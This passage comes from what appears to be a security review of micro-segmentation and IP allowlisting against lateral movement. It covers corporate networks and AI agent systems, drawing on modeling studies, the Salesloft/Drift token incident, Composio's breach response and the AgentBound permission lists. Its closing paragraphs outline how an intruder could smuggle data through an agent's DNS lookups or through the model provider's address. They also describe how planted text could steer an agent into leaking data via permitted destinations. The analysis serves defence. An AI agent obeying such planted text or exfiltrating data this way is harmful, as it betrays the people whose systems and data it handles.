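The university data also included a scan of software vulnerabilities, which made it possible to count possible attacks as well as connections. The number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455. The shortest path still took two steps, so an attacker who knew the best route would need no more steps than before. The estimated risk that an attacker compromises a given machine fell by only 20% on average, because segmentation does not repair the vulnerabilities. The paper's summary gives improvements of 60% to 90%, which describes the drop in connections and paths better than the drop in risk.

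Nobody attacked either network for this study. The study also assumes a flat network, which makes the starting point look as bad as possible. One of the four researchers works for ditno, which sells micro-segmentation. The modest figures for paths and risk deserve more confidence than the large ones because they are less favorable to the company's product.

Other models also show that segmentation reduces the spread of an intrusion, but the size of the effect varies. In the network modeled in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), an attacker could compromise more than half of the machines if the company did nothing. Combining segmentation with stronger protection of individual machines greatly reduced that share. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) multiplies the chances of success along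 each path and combines the alternative paths to score how easily an attacker moves and how large the blast radius is. Both scores fell when the model restricted remote desktop and SSH, two common ways to control another machine.

*BRIDG-ICS* (2025) models a factory network in which an attacker starts from a misconfigured message server. Security controls reduced the number of industrial controllers the attacker could reach only from nine to seven, but they also cut the route to the controller responsible for safety, which a count of machines does not show.

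### Tests by attackers

Tests in which skilled people try to cross the zones would be stronger evidence than a model, but there are very few. Basta and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to measure the overall effect of micro-segmentation, which timed how long an attacker took to move through a simulated network. They objected that the result depended on the attacker's skill.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a segmented system of agents. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements but proposes an experiment in which researchers switch off the upper layers of the defence and check whether a lower one alone prevents the harm. The available demonstrations, such as Padilla's probes and GitGuardian's test at Smithery, attack systems without zones. They show what happens when the boundaries are missing, which is a good reason to build them, but they don't measure how well boundaries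 hold.

### A stolen token at the wrong address

In *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Okta reports that when it learned of the breach behind the August 2025 Drift campaign, it checked its logs and found attempts to use a stolen Drift token. The attempts failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from listed IP addresses, and the intruder's was not on the list.

Cloudflare's Salesforce account, by contrast, let the intruder in from addresses outside Drift's published range. The same restriction would presumably have refused those requests.

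Customers can restrict a program to known IP addresses only if the vendor publishes the addresses its product connects from and the service it connects to lets customers enforce them. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Salesforce offered the setting and Drift had published its addresses before the attack. Other customers could therefore have applied the restriction too, but nobody has published how many did.

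This is better evidence than most incidents provide, because in each case the same intruder tried the same kind of stolen credential against the same service, and Okta's logs show which control stopped the attempt. Okta sells identity software, but the setting that stopped the attempt is part of Salesforce. The evidence still has two weaknesses. The intruder had access to hundreds of other accounts and so had little reason to work around Okta's block. The intruder also took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment, and may have been able to send requests from Drift's real IP addresses, which Okta's rule would have allowed.

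Okta had required these controls of its critical suppliers since late 2023. It also used Gainsight, and was again unaffected when attackers stole Gainsight's tokens, starting in late October 2025, in a campaign that exposed more than 200 organizations. Okta's account of that campaign does not mention a refused attempt, so the second case is weaker evidence for the address rule.

### Costs

Okta says that restricting its employees' access to Salesforce by IP address took significant effort because it had to put all of them on a cloud-based private network with fixed exit points. Restricting programs' access is easier because they usually connect from a fairly fixed range of addresses, but Okta notes that many hosted services don't offer address restrictions.

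Composio imposed the rule during its breach, and some customers with valid keys received "forbidden" errors (code 403). It told customers whose address had changed to add the new one to the list. It told those whose programs had no fixed address to create a new key without any restriction. This replaced any key the intruder had stolen, but the rule would not protect the new key if it were stolen later.

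CISA recommends a slower method, in which a company works through one application at a time. It identifies the application's dependencies, writes the rules, and first runs them in a permissive mode that reports violations without blocking anything. Composio had no time for this. Such a trial is also less reliable for agents, because they choose their tools as they run. If the finance agent needs a file server only at the end of the quarter, a mid-quarter trial will miss that connection.

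Smaller zones limit lateral movement better than larger ones, but CISA warns that they are harder to develop and maintain. Some of this work can be automated. *AgentBound* (2025) generates a list of permissions for each MCP tool server and enforces it while the server runs, with almost no slowdown. The servers' developers received 96 generated lists for review, and those who replied confirmed 80.9% as correct. The rest needed changes, and using them without review would have broken some tools or left others with too much access.

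Micro-segmentation has drawbacks. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) reports that early firewall software on individual machines isolated programs well but used a lot of the machines' resources. Podala Narasimha compares the Kubernetes services of the three large cloud providers. Amazon's built-in network rules cannot filter by domain name, so customers must add other software. Microsoft's filter is a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second per running unit, and Google's handles at most 50 addresses per domain name.

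If each zone also has its own credential issuer, calls between zones need extra authentication. Taipale and Lainio measured how much time this adds when it uses a combination of current and quantum-resistant cryptography. The average ranged from 0.03 milliseconds per call on a local connection to 15.6 milliseconds on a slow one that lost data. They also point out that network zones and credential issuers are separate choices, so a company can divide its network completely and still have every server trust one login service.

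### Hosted services, changing addresses and allowed paths

Outside vendors may host many of the company's systems, such as email, payments and code, and the company cannot place its own gateway in front of those. NIST suggests identity-based rules for such services, but the company's shared key cannot support them. Restricting which network addresses can connect helps if the vendor offers that option, but it is less precise when an integration platform makes the calls. If the platform uses the same addresses for all its customers, the restriction cannot separate one customer's agents from another's.

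Agents often have no fixed address either. A coding agent on a laptop moves between home, office and hotel networks, and one in the cloud may get a new address each time it starts. The company can route all its agents through one exit with a fixed address, which lets services reject outsiders. But all five agents then arrive from the same address, so a service can't tell them apart by address or by their shared key.

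A list of permitted host names also does not restrict what data the agent sends to them. If a vendor offers email and files under one host name, a rule that lets the agent reach email also lets it reach files. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets the agent look up any domain name, and an intruder could hide small amounts of data in those lookups. The list must also include the language model's address, so an intruder who can run code on the agent's machine might send stolen data to the model's provider under a different account.

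An attacker who controls the agent through planted text can, without needing to run code, have it make permitted calls to permitted destinations, such as adding a customer's address to a ticket reply. The Comment and Control attacks used a permitted destination in this way.
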